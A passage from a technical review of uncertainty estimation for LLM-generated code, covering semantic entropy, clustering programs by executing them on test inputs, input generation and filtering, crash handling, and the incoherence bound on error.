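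The same experiments give reason to doubt what that entropy measured. When Foodeei and colleagues made the model start its programs with different first tokens, the average semantic entropy rose to 0.71, while the share of failing programs fell from 77 to 61 per cent. A reader who took higher entropy as a warning would therefore have chosen the set with more failures. These averages compare two ways of generating code, so they don't measure how well the score ranks problems within either one.

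Bouchard and colleagues measured the ranking with stronger models and DeBERTa-large as the NLI model. On Python and SQL, DeBERTa-large put all eleven programs (the main answer and ten samples) into a single cluster for more than 80 per cent of the problems. On Java it occasionally formed two or three clusters. In the leap-year example, such a false merge would put all ten programs into one cluster. The entropy would then be 0, as it would be if all ten were right, instead of 0.90 nats.

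A score that is 0 for nearly every problem can't rank most of them against each other. AUROC counts a correct and a wrong program with equal scores as half a success, so a score that never varies gets exactly 0.5. GPT-4o-mini solved 51 per cent of the Python problems. Even if it had got every problem with more than one cluster wrong, those problems would have made up at most about 41 per cent of its wrong answers, and the AUROC could not have passed 0.70.

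The actual figures were much lower. Bouchard and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.56 on Java, 0.47 to 0.58 on SQL, and 0.50 to 0.53 on Python, apart from one Python result of 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ranges cover both NLI-based entropy and a score that only counts the NLI clusters.

The exception doesn't necessarily mean that the NLI model handled Gemini 2.5 Pro's code any better. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only about 95 of the 1,055 Python problems wrong, so a small number of splits among those problems is enough to produce a respectable score. If the NLI model had split the programs for 46 of them and for none of the problems Gemini 2.5 Pro got right, the AUROC would be 0.74. The same 46 splits among GPT-4o-mini's roughly 517 wrong answers would give 0.54.

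### What a continuous score keeps

Bouchard and colleagues also tested a score that uses the NLI model without forming clusters. The score compares the main answer with each sample by taking 1 minus the model's probability of "contradiction" and averaging over both orders of the pair. It then averages the results over the ten samples. This non-contradiction score reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL, although clusters from the same kind of model had been almost useless.

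Clustering keeps only the most probable label for each pair and discards the probabilities. Suppose the NLI model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.02 for every pair of programs on one task and 0.20 for every pair on another, with "entailment" always the most probable label. Both tasks get one cluster and an entropy of 0, but their non-contradiction scores are 0.98 and 0.80. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the tasks, so the score can be useful even if all its values are too high, as long as it tends to be a little lower when the main answer is wrong. Averaging over ten samples also reduces some of the noise in single comparisons.

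Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, had made a similar point about natural language. Hard clusters separate "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as "apple" from "house". Their method builds a table of graded similarities between answers, which can come from NLI probabilities, scales it so that its diagonal adds to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity *s* between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Complete similarity gives an entropy of 0, a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.20 nats, and one of 0.6 gives 0.50. No similarity gives 0.69, the same as for two hard clusters with one answer each. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any set of clusters, some such table reproduces the semantic entropy exactly, so their method includes semantic entropy as a special case.

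A graded score still depends on the NLI model, which may respond mostly to surface resemblance when it compares code. In the same comparison, CodeBLEU similarity, which uses no NLI model, did better than the non-contradiction score on Python. On SQL, the non-contradiction score did about as well as the share of samples that a language-model judge called equivalent to the main answer. Bouchard and colleagues think this is because SQL is closer to English, since a query such as `SELECT height, weight FROM mytable` can almost be read as a sentence. If so, the score works best on code that resembles the text the NLI model was trained on.

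### Keeping the formula and changing the groups

The entropy formula isn't specific to language. It needs only a list of clusters and their shares, and *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that any procedure that groups programs by equivalent behaviour can supply them. When the language-model judge of Bouchard and colleagues replaced the NLI model, entropy had an AUROC above 0.8 on Python for all five models. Counting the new clusters instead of computing their entropy made almost no difference, giving an AUROC within 0.005 of the entropy's for each model.

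Predicting the entropy from a model's internal activations, without drawing samples, has not solved the problem so far. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that such probes correlate only weakly with correctness on code. The grouping step itself has to change from checking whether two texts imply each other to checking whether two programs return the same results. Symbolic tools and language-model judges try to determine this by examining the code. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* takes the more direct approach of running the programs and comparing their outputs.

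## How are programs grouped by running them, and what do the test inputs miss?

Researchers first compared programs by running them to choose among samples, and only later to measure uncertainty. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, which could draw a million programs for a problem but submit only ten. AlphaCode first discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99 per cent of the programs but could still leave thousands, many of them equivalent. It then ran the remaining programs on new inputs generated by a separately trained model, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. For a version with one billion parameters, this grouping raised the share of problems solved from 24.2 to 28.4 per cent with a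 million samples, but made no clear difference with a thousand.

Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) reached much the same rule in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*. They used minimum Bayes risk selection, which picks the answer with the smallest expected loss against the model's other answers. The loss for a pair of programs is 0 if they give the same output on every test input, and 1 otherwise. A program in a cluster of *s* out of *N* samples has a total loss of *N − s*, so programs in the largest cluster have the smallest loss. On Spider, a set of database-query tasks, this rule got 63.6 per cent right with 25 samples from Codex and one test input per task, compared with 50.8 per cent for greedy decoding.

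The AlphaCode paper suggests that large clusters do well because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike. If so, a cluster's size is also evidence about whether its programs are correct. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) combined cluster size with test results and token probabilities in a small statistical model that estimates how likely a program is to be correct.

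### Functional clustering

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, dropped the statistical model and used cluster mass itself as the confidence score. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw *n* programs for the task.
2. Ask a model for *m* valid test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage faulty code can do), and record each program's output vector.
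4. Put programs with identical output vectors in the same cluster.
5. If the largest cluster holds at least a share τ of the samples, return any program from it. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 requests only test inputs because a model that cannot solve a task may also get the expected outputs wrong. The algorithm needs *n × m* program runs, but these usually take much less time than the calls to the model. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with models available only through a company's interface.

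In the leap-year example, the four test years give clusters with masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm returns one of the six correct programs, and at 0.7 it abstains. The result changes if the model leaves some of those years out of its list:

| Test years | Cluster masses | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, 2024, 1900, 2000 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 2023, 2024, 2000 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 |
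| 2023, 2024, 1900 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 2023, 2024 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the test inputs leave out the year 2000, the largest cluster has a reported confidence of 0.9, which passes a threshold of 0.7. But three of its nine programs are wrong, so a program chosen at random from the cluster will be wrong one time in three.

Removing a test input can merge clusters but never split them. So if all the inputs are valid and the programs are deterministic, the only error a finite list can cause is grouping together programs that differ on some valid input that isn't on the list.

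Cluster mass and entropy can rank tasks differently by uncertainty. If a hundred samples split 60 to 40 between two behaviours, the largest mass is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67 nats. If 60 samples agree and the other 40 all behave differently, the largest mass is still 0.6, but the entropy is 2.15 nats. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, compared the two scores on four models and two benchmarks. They used F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of tasks calling for abstention that the method caught. Each score did better in four of the eight model-benchmark pairs. The comparison may be unfair to entropy, because they used the flawed unweighted average over clusters.

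### What the concentration bound limits

The observed cluster mass is only an estimate, since another hundred samples would give a slightly different share. Let *C* be the probability that a new sample falls in a particular cluster, and let τ be a threshold above *C*. Ravuri and Amarasinghe prove that the chance of at least a share τ of *n* independent samples falling in that cluster is at most:

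exp(−n · KL(τ, C)), where KL(τ, C) = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To prove the bound, let *S* be the number of samples in the cluster. For any positive λ, *S* reaches *n*τ exactly when e^(λS) reaches e^(λnτ). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average of e^(λS), divided by e^(λnτ). Because the samples are independent, that average is (1 − C + Ce^λ)^n. Choosing the λ that minimizes the result gives the bound.

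The bound falls quickly as *n* grows, at a rate that depends on both the threshold τ and its gap from *C*. For a gap of 0.2, Ravuri and Amarasinghe quote a divergence of about 0.14, which limits the chance to about one in a million with a hundred samples. That divergence is about right for a threshold of 0.95 and a true mass of 0.75. For a threshold of 0.7 and a true mass of 0.5, the divergence is only 0.08, and the limit rises to about 1 in 3,700. With ten samples, a common number in other studies, a behaviour with a true mass of 0.5 reaches the 0.7 threshold about 17 per cent of the time.

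The bound also applies only to a cluster fixed in advance, but the algorithm picks whichever cluster turns out to be largest. If two behaviours each have a true mass of 0.5, the chance that one of them reaches an estimated mass of 0.7 is twice the chance that a particular one does.

Most importantly, the bound limits the error in estimating a cluster's mass, but it doesn't guarantee that the programs in the cluster are correct. If a model makes the same mistake in 95 per cent of its programs, a hundred samples will give an accurate estimate of about 0.95, and the algorithm will return a wrong program. More samples make that outcome more certain. Treating a large mass as evidence of correctness assumes that wrong programs behave in many different ways, and only experiments can test that assumption.

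### How well cluster mass worked

Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested the assumption on 219 LiveCodeBench tasks, with 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each task. GPT-4o wrote the test inputs. A randomly chosen program solved 34 per cent of the tasks on average, and always returning a program from the largest cluster solved 49 per cent. With a threshold that kept errors to 2 per cent, the method solved 31 per cent of the tasks and abstained on most of the rest. Seven tasks accepted several outputs, which violates the assumption that only one behaviour is correct. Excluding those tasks raised the share solved at that threshold from 31 to 37 per cent.

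That 2 per cent appears to be a share of all tasks, although the paper describes it as the error rate of returned answers. On the 219 tasks, a zero-error threshold gave 33 correct answers and a 1 per cent threshold gave 36. The 1 per cent threshold must have returned at least one wrong answer, which would already be more than 2 per cent of the answers it returned. If the 2 per cent threshold returned 68 correct answers and four wrong ones, which is just under 2 per cent of the 219 tasks, about one in 18 returned answers was wrong.

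Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds on the same tasks they used to report the results, so new tasks would probably show more errors. Even if they had fixed a threshold beforehand, 33 correct answers and no wrong ones would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 9 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

No wrong answer had a cluster mass above 0.57. But each model supplied half the samples, so any cluster with a mass above 0.5 must contain programs from both models. The absence of wrong answers above 0.57 is therefore partly evidence that agreement between two models indicates correctness, and a mass of 0.6 from one model's samples may be less reliable.

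Ravuri and Amarasinghe also report separate results for five models. For each model, they chose the threshold at which the method solved as many tasks as a single sample would. The table gives percentages of all tasks.

| Model | Solved, with or without the threshold | Wrong if the model always answers | Wrong with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68 | 32 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 34 | 10 |
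| GPT-4.1-nano | 46 | 54 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22 | 78 | 12 |

For every model, the method removed most of the wrong answers without reducing the number of tasks solved. It abstained on some tasks and gained correct answers on others, where the largest cluster was right more often than a random sample.

The researchers inspected the programs for every task whose largest cluster failed. The most common fault, on 52 tasks, was that a valid approach ran too slowly for the contest's time limit. On 17 tasks the algorithm was wrong, on 14 the programs ignored a condition in the task, on 12 they were incomplete, and on 10 they contained a one-line mistake. The other seven were the tasks with several valid outputs.

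The most confident errors came from ignored conditions. When the researchers excluded the 14 tasks with these errors and the seven with several valid outputs, the number of correct answers that could be accepted without any errors rose from 33 to 54. Excluding the tasks with wrong algorithms, incomplete programs or one-line slips instead left the number at 33. The researchers found the same pattern on HumanEval in the only four wrong answers above the threshold. One of these tasks asked for numbers to be sorted by the sum of their digits but didn't explain how to treat the minus sign of a negative number. After the researchers added a clarifying sentence to each of the four descriptions, the model solved all four tasks with high confidence.

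Ravuri and Amarasinghe's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that clustering effectively eliminates random slips. After they removed the tasks with wrong algorithms, ignored conditions or several valid outputs, the zero-error threshold gave 78 correct answers. Removing the incomplete programs and one-line slips as well raised this to 107, so some of those simple mistakes must have formed larger clusters than many correct solutions.

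*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* also supports grouping by behaviour, with evidence from a larger set of 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks. With ten samples and ten test inputs per task, plain entropy over behaviour clusters predicted whether GPT-4o-mini's first program was correct, with an AUROC of 0.82. However, the test inputs were variations on the benchmark's own inputs, which a user with a new task would not have.

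### How likely random inputs are to miss a difference

Suppose two programs give different outputs on a share δ of generated inputs. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − δ, and *m* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − δ)^m. If they all miss it, the method puts the two programs in the same cluster.

The Gregorian calendar repeats its leap-year pattern every 400 years. If the test years are random, a program that omits the 400-year rule differs from a correct one on 1 year in 400, so δ is 0.0025. A program that checks only divisibility by 4 differs on the three other century years in each cycle. The table also includes a cruder program that treats every even year as a leap year.

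| Program compared with the full rule | δ | Missed after 10 years | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the 400-year rule | 0.0025 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Checks only divisibility by 4 | 0.0075 | 0.93 | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Accepts every even year | 0.2575 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Ten random years usually expose the crude program, but about 1,200 are needed for a 95 per cent chance of exposing the missing 400-year rule. Testing the year 2000 always exposes it. Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that hundreds of random inputs are enough in practice because most real faults affect a sizeable share of inputs. That may be true of many faults, but people and hidden tests use special cases such as the year 2000 far more often than a uniform random generator would.

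The formula assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A list written by a model doesn't meet that assumption. It may include 2000 as an obvious special case, or consist of a hundred ordinary years that all test the same thing.

### Where the inputs come from

A model can write test inputs that fit the task description and include special cases, such as empty lists, that a random generator might rarely produce. But Valentin and colleagues warn that a model's code may look better on the model's own inputs than on those from a different model. For example, a model that omits the 400-year rule from its leap-year code may also omit the year 2000 from its test inputs, even though that year would expose the error.

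Mutation fuzzing starts from a few seed inputs and changes them at random while preserving their types. It might add 1 to a number, shuffle a list or replace a character in a string. This takes little compute, and the new inputs usually keep the right format, but they sometimes break the task's other rules. They also depend on the seeds. Valentin and colleagues used the benchmarks' own test inputs as seeds to avoid favouring any model, and *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* did the same in its main experiments.

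That paper also measured how much the seeds helped by replacing them with random values of the types that each task's function expects. AUROC fell for every score, by 0.014 to 0.087, across MBPP, LiveCodeBench and three programming languages in HumanEval-X. On LiveCodeBench, the better of the paper's two scores fell from 0.844 to 0.787. The scores remained useful, but results that rely on a benchmark's inputs overstate how well the scores would work for a user who doesn't have those inputs.

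The AlphaCode researchers found a similar need for more inputs when they marked programs as right or wrong. With an average of 12 tests per contest problem, 62 per cent of the passing solutions they checked by hand were wrong. That share fell to 4 per cent after they mutated existing inputs to reach an average of 204 tests and removed problems with too few useful tests. They kept a mutated input only if 30 known correct solutions gave the same output on it. This is a good check for building a benchmark, but someone measuring uncertainty has no correct solutions to use.

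Coverage-guided fuzzing also mutates inputs, but favours those that reach parts of the code no earlier input has reached. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) combines it with a language model, which writes a generator that turns raw bytes into valid inputs. The fuzzer mutates the bytes. Before fuzzing, the tool checks that the generator compiles, that it handles 100 random byte sequences without failing, and that a reference program runs normally on the results. If a check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The tool then compares two programs on up to 1,000 distinct inputs.

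Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, each pairing a reference solution with another program for the same task. When the other program was the reference with one small edit, the tool detected every pair that the benchmarks' own tests had shown to differ. When a person or a model had written the other program independently, it detected 92 per cent of such pairs. On average, its inputs covered 96 per cent of the branches in the Python references and 99 per cent in the Java ones. This near-complete coverage did not expose every difference, because two programs may disagree on only some of the inputs that reach a branch.

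Coverage can still guide a search towards rare cases. If a leap-year program has a separate branch for multiples of 400, the fuzzer favours years that reach it, but a program that only calls `calendar.isleap` has no such branch in its own code. Using the tool to measure uncertainty would also require replacing the reference, probably with one of the samples, and that sample may crash on valid inputs.

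A more targeted approach is to show a language model two programs and ask for an input on which they differ. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) presents ProbeGen, in which the model writes code that generates inputs, sees both programs' outputs and tries again if they all match. On LBPP, a benchmark of Python tasks, ProbeGen found that 18 per cent of the sampled programs that had passed the benchmark's tests were not equivalent to the reference solutions. Clustering programs with ProbeGen and choosing from the largest cluster improved pass@1 by about 10 per cent. When programs behave identically on all existing tests, *BACE* (2026) similarly asks a model for an input generator that might separate them.

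Such a search can find the year 2000 without a thousand random attempts. But it takes far more computation than running tests, because it queries a model for each comparison, and it can find differences that nobody cares about. In an example from Allamanis and Yin, two programs count how often a string appears in a text, ignoring upper and lower case. They differ only because one converts the whole text to lower case at once and the other converts each character separately, which gives different results for the Greek letter sigma at the end of a word. Whether that should count as a difference depends on whether anyone will use the program on Greek text.

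### Why more inputs may not improve the ranking

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* found no measurable trend in the accuracy of its uncertainty scores when it raised the number of test inputs from 10 to 1,000, for four models on 50 LiveCodeBench tasks, even though more inputs reduce the chance of a false merge. Using very few programs and inputs did reduce accuracy somewhat. On the full benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC was 0.783 with three programs and three inputs, compared with 0.844 with ten of each.

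This result is consistent with the miss formula, which gives the chance that the test inputs miss a particular difference. The score in the experiment weights each disagreement by the share of inputs on which it occurs. For programs that run without crashing, a difference on 1 year in 400 adds at most 0.0025 to that score on average, whether there are ten test years or a thousand. Extra inputs only make the score less noisy.

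Plain clustering is more sensitive because a single differing output splits a cluster. Even so, extra inputs help mainly by exposing differences that are moderately frequent. Ten inputs expose most of the frequent ones, and a thousand can still miss very rare ones. Exposing a difference also improves the AUROC only if one of the programs fails the benchmark's hidden tests. With only 50 tasks, a small improvement would be hard to detect.

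Using more inputs does affect a measure that depends on whether the programs ever disagree. Valentin and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-4o made some errors and measured the share where its programs disagreed at least once. On MBPP, this share rose from 68 per cent with 100 inputs to 74 per cent with 10,000. On HumanEval, it rose from 66 to 73 per cent with 1,000 inputs and then levelled off. These gains are small for so many extra runs, which suggests that the sampled programs share most of the remaining errors.

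### Invalid inputs

Invalid inputs cause the opposite error, a false split. Zhou and colleagues give the example of testing programs that compute the *n*-th Fibonacci number with a negative *n*. One correct program may raise an error, another may return 0, and a third may call itself until the stack overflows. All three are equivalent on valid inputs, but their output vectors differ.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* examines a LiveCodeBench task where this happened. The task replaces every digit of each number in a list with that number's largest digit, so 523 becomes 555, and adds up the results. It allows only positive numbers, but the fuzzer produced negative ones. For −5, eight of the ten sampled programs replace the minus sign as if it were a digit and return 55, while the other two crash. The largest cluster therefore had a mass of 0.8,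 although all ten programs agree on every positive number.

According to the AlphaCode paper, even invalid inputs can be useful for grouping programs. This is reasonable for AlphaCode, which could submit ten programs. If correct programs behave differently on an invalid input and split into two clusters, AlphaCode might waste only one submission. But the same split lowers the confidence reported by an uncertainty score.

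Zhou and colleagues try to remove invalid inputs by first discarding those on which too many of the sampled programs crash, then those that produce the most varied outputs. Across four models and two benchmarks, this filtering improved the precision of abstentions based on cluster mass by 11 percentage points on average. Precision here is the share of abstentions that were justified, meaning that three random samples would all have been wrong more than 20 per cent of the time.

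The second part of the filter is risky because varied outputs may also mean that the input is valid and the model is unsure. In the leap-year example, the samples split seven to three on the year 2000, nine to one on 1900, and not at all on 2023 and 2024. The filter would therefore remove 2000 first, causing the same false merge as before. Zhou and colleagues limit this risk by capping how many inputs the filter can remove and keeping those whose outputs vary little.

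Another approach checks inputs without using the samples. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system for the International Olympiad in Informatics in which a model writes several programs that check whether an input obeys the task's rules. The system keeps an input if at least 75 per cent of these checkers accept it. Dristi and Dwyer instead accept an input if the reference program runs normally on it. Only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference program fail, but a program can run normally on an invalid input, like the Fibonacci program that returns 0.

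### Crashes, slow programs and effects that outputs don't show

Crashes are common enough that how a method counts them matters. In the LiveCodeBench experiments with fuzzed inputs, 20 to 27 per cent of program runs crashed, depending on the model. On 10 to 15 per cent of the inputs, every sampled program crashed.

Published methods use different rules. Shi and colleagues treat a crashed program as equivalent to no other, even one that crashes in the same way. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* treats crashes as the same outcome if they have the same type of error. Allamanis and Yin treat all errors as the same, and Dristi and Dwyer count two failures as agreement. The Olympiad system discards any cluster that gives an empty output on any input. Suppose four of ten samples return the right result on some input, three crash with one type of error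 and three with another:

| Rule for crashes | Cluster sizes | Largest mass | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to no other program | 4, and six of 1 | 0.4 | 1.75 |
| Equivalent if the error type matches | 4, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| All equivalent | 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Discarded | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |

Under the third rule, the largest cluster consists of programs that crash. Under the fourth, the model looks certain because the calculation leaves out the six failures. Discarding crashed programs makes sense when choosing one to submit, but it removes useful evidence from an uncertainty score. Dividing by all ten samples would keep that evidence and give the remaining cluster a mass of 0.4.

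A program that never finishes gives no output, so every method needs a time limit. Valentin and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per execution, and the LiveCodeBench experiments allowed 0.2 seconds per input. Fewer than 2 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems had any timeout, and limits of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds gave AUROCs only 0.02 to 0.03 lower for plain entropy. A short limit can separate a slow correct program from a fast one, while a long limit groups them together even though a contest would reject the slow one. The 52 slow solutions in Ravuri and Amarasinghe's audit show how often this can matter for hard problems.

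Even normal outputs can be hard to compare. Adding the same decimal numbers in a different order may change the last digit of the result, so exact comparison can put equivalent programs in different clusters. Allamanis and Yin treat very close numbers as equal. But two numbers can both be close to a third without being close to each other, so the clusters may depend on the order in which a method compares the programs, as they can with an entailment model.

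Programs that use random numbers or the current time can give different outputs each time they run. Zhou and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks for this reason, and Allamanis and Yin require deterministic code. Fixing the random seed helps only if the programs draw random numbers in the same order, and different programs often don't.

Side effects, the changes a program makes beyond returning a result, can cause false merges that no extra test input would correct. Dristi and Dwyer compare only returned values and printed text, so their tool does not detect differences in the files programs write or the shared data they change. For example, two programs might print the same message saying a folder was tidied, even though one moved the old files to an archive and the other deleted them.

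## How should disagreement between programs be measured?

Behaviour clusters show whether two programs differ, but not how often. In the leap-year example, samples 1 and 7 fall into different clusters because they disagree on one of the four test years, and the clusters would be the same if they disagreed on all four. Valentin and colleagues measure disagreement one output at a time, which lets them prove a link between disagreement and error.

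### Incoherence and error

The pointwise error *E* is the probability that a randomly drawn program gives the wrong output on an input drawn at random from a distribution that represents ordinary use. The incoherence *I* is the probability that two independently drawn programs give different outputs on an input drawn from the same distribution. Estimating *I* requires only running the programs, without the oracle for correct outputs that estimating *E* requires.

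Valentin and colleagues prove that *I* ≤ 2*E*, so the error is at least half the incoherence. If two programs give different outputs on an input, at least one of them doesn't match the right output. The chance that they differ is therefore at most the sum of their chances of being wrong, which is *E* + *E*.

The leap-year samples show the calculation. Suppose the four test years are equally likely and the ten samples represent everything the model would write.

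| Test year | Share of outputs that are wrong | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| 1900 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| 2000 | 0.3 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The incoherence is 0.15, so the error must be at least 0.075. The true error is 0.10.

Two programs agree whenever both are right, which gives a slightly higher floor. Both are right with probability at least (1 − *E*)², so *E* is at least 1 − √(1 − *I*), or 0.078 for the leap-year samples. The gap between the two floors grows with the incoherence. If no two programs ever agree, the first floor is only 0.5, while the second is 1, the correct value.

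Neither result gives an upper bound on the error. If every program produces the same wrong output, the incoherence is 0 and the error is 1.

Pointwise error is also much lower than the failure rate, 1 − pass@1. Four of the ten leap-year programs are wrong on some test year, so a random program fails with probability 0.4, but a random output is wrong with probability 0.10. Valentin and colleagues prove the same inequality for whole programs, so the failure rate is at least half the probability that two programs behave differently. For the leap-year programs, that probability is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, so the failure rate is at least 0.27.

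The proof needs each input to have exactly one right output. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, the conference version of the work, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) assume a correct and deterministic reference program for every task. If a task asks for any two numbers that add up to 10, one program may return 3 and 7 and another 4 and 6, and their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Richter and Papadakis (2026) point out in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that a vague task doesn't always cause disagreement.

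The claim that incoherence "never produces false positives" rests on the same assumption. The experiments treat the output of the benchmark's reference solution as correct on every generated input, even an invalid one. If two programs give different outputs, at least one must differ from the reference and so counts as wrong. The absence of false positives therefore follows from the definitions and would have held for any model.

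### What agreement guarantees

A single disagreement proves that the incoherence, and hence the error, is above zero. Agreement gives weaker evidence. Valentin and colleagues describe a test that repeatedly draws two new programs and a new input, and stops at the first disagreement. If the incoherence is at least ε, all *N* draws miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^*N*. Keeping that probability below δ takes

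*N* = ln δ / ln(1 − ε) draws, rounded up.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 299 draws. If none of them shows a disagreement, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the incoherence is below 0.01. Estimating the incoherence to within 0.01 at the same confidence takes 18,445 draws by the formula that Valentin and colleagues use.

Those 299 draws need 598 separate programs for one task, which is too many for most uses. In their experiments, Valentin and colleagues therefore draw ten programs once and pick pairs from that pool. One comparison in ten is then between a program and itself, which makes the estimate 10 per cent too low on average.

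A fixed pool also weakens the guarantee, because extra comparisons among the same ten programs give no information about the others the model might have written. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's programs are wrong on every input and the rest are right. The true incoherence is then 0.095, nearly ten times the limit above. But about 60 per cent of the time, a sample of ten contains no wrong programs, so no test input can produce a disagreement. Even if all ten programs agree on every input, up to about a quarter of the model's programs could behave differently at the 95 per cent confidence level.

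### Results for sixteen models

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 models, using HumanEval and 426 hand-checked MBPP tasks. They drew ten programs per task at temperature 0.6 and ran their tool, DiffTrust, with 1,000 generated inputs. The table gives averages over the models.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise error | 10.5% | 30.1% |
| Incoherence | 5.6% | 12.0% |
| Tasks with some error where programs disagreed | 66% | 69% |
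| Error on tasks where no programs disagreed | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Half the average incoherence is a guaranteed lower bound on the error. This bound is 2.8 per cent on HumanEval, about a quarter of the error there, and 6.0 per cent on MBPP, about a fifth.

Valentin and colleagues say that about two-thirds of incorrect programs are detected, but the detection rates are percentages of tasks, not programs. A disagreement shows only that at least one of the ten programs is wrong on some input. When the leap-year programs split seven to three on the year 2000, a user cannot tell from the split alone which side is right.

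Detection rates also varied widely around the averages. On HumanEval, the rate was 92 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, and 28 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the lowest error. For Claude 4 Opus, tasks without disagreement had an error of 6.0 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent over all tasks, so agreement was almost no reason to trust a program more. Incoherence therefore worked worst on the models that people would most want to use, at least on these short tasks.

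Sampling more programs reveals more errors, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o, two programs revealed errors on 33 per cent of the affected HumanEval tasks and 40 per cent of the affected MBPP tasks. Ten programs raised these rates to 70 and 72 per cent, and fifty raised them to 82 and 81 per cent. On MBPP, going from ten programs to fifty raised the cost from 9 to 44 dollars. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the HumanEval rate from 56 to 76 per cent at almost no extra cost, and the rate also rose on MBPP.

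Incoherence can also be used to rank models. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models twice, once by the share of tasks with any disagreement and once by the share with any error. The rank correlation was 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP, and they conclude that incoherence can reliably replace oracle-based evaluation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the agreement depends on counting tasks. Ranking the same models by average incoherence and average error instead gives a correlation of 0.88 on HumanEval but only 0.57 on MBPP. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick has the third-lowest incoherence but the eleventh-lowest error, while DeepSeek-V3 ranks tenth for incoherence and second for error. A developer could also improve a model's incoherence ranking by making its output less varied, without correcting any mistakes.

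### Graded distances between behaviours

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* sorts uncertainty scores by four design choices:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| How to tell whether programs behave alike | Entailment models, text similarity, a language-model judge, symbolic tools, running the programs |
| What to aggregate | Only the cluster masses (marginal), or comparisons between behaviours (pairwise) |
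| Which behaviours to compare | All pairs, or one chosen behaviour against the others |
| How to score a difference | Yes or no, or by degree |

Entropy is a marginal score, so it ignores how far apart the clusters are. The researchers argue that existing pairwise scores record little more than whether two programs agree, and they propose two scores that use a graded distance. The distance *d*ᵢⱼ between clusters *i* and *j* is the average of the values assigned to each test input. The value is 0 if the outputs are equal, and 1 if they differ or only one program crashes. If both crash, it is 0.8 for different types of error and 0.6 for the same type.

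Semantic Distance Entropy (SDE) adds up the distances between all pairs of clusters, weighted by the cluster masses *p*:

SDE = Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*

Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy (DSDE) measures distances only from cluster *c*, which contains the program that the user will receive:

DSDE = Σ *p*ᵢ *d*꜀ᵢ, summed over all clusters *i* other than *c*

In the experiments, that program is the first sample, so *c* need not be the largest cluster.

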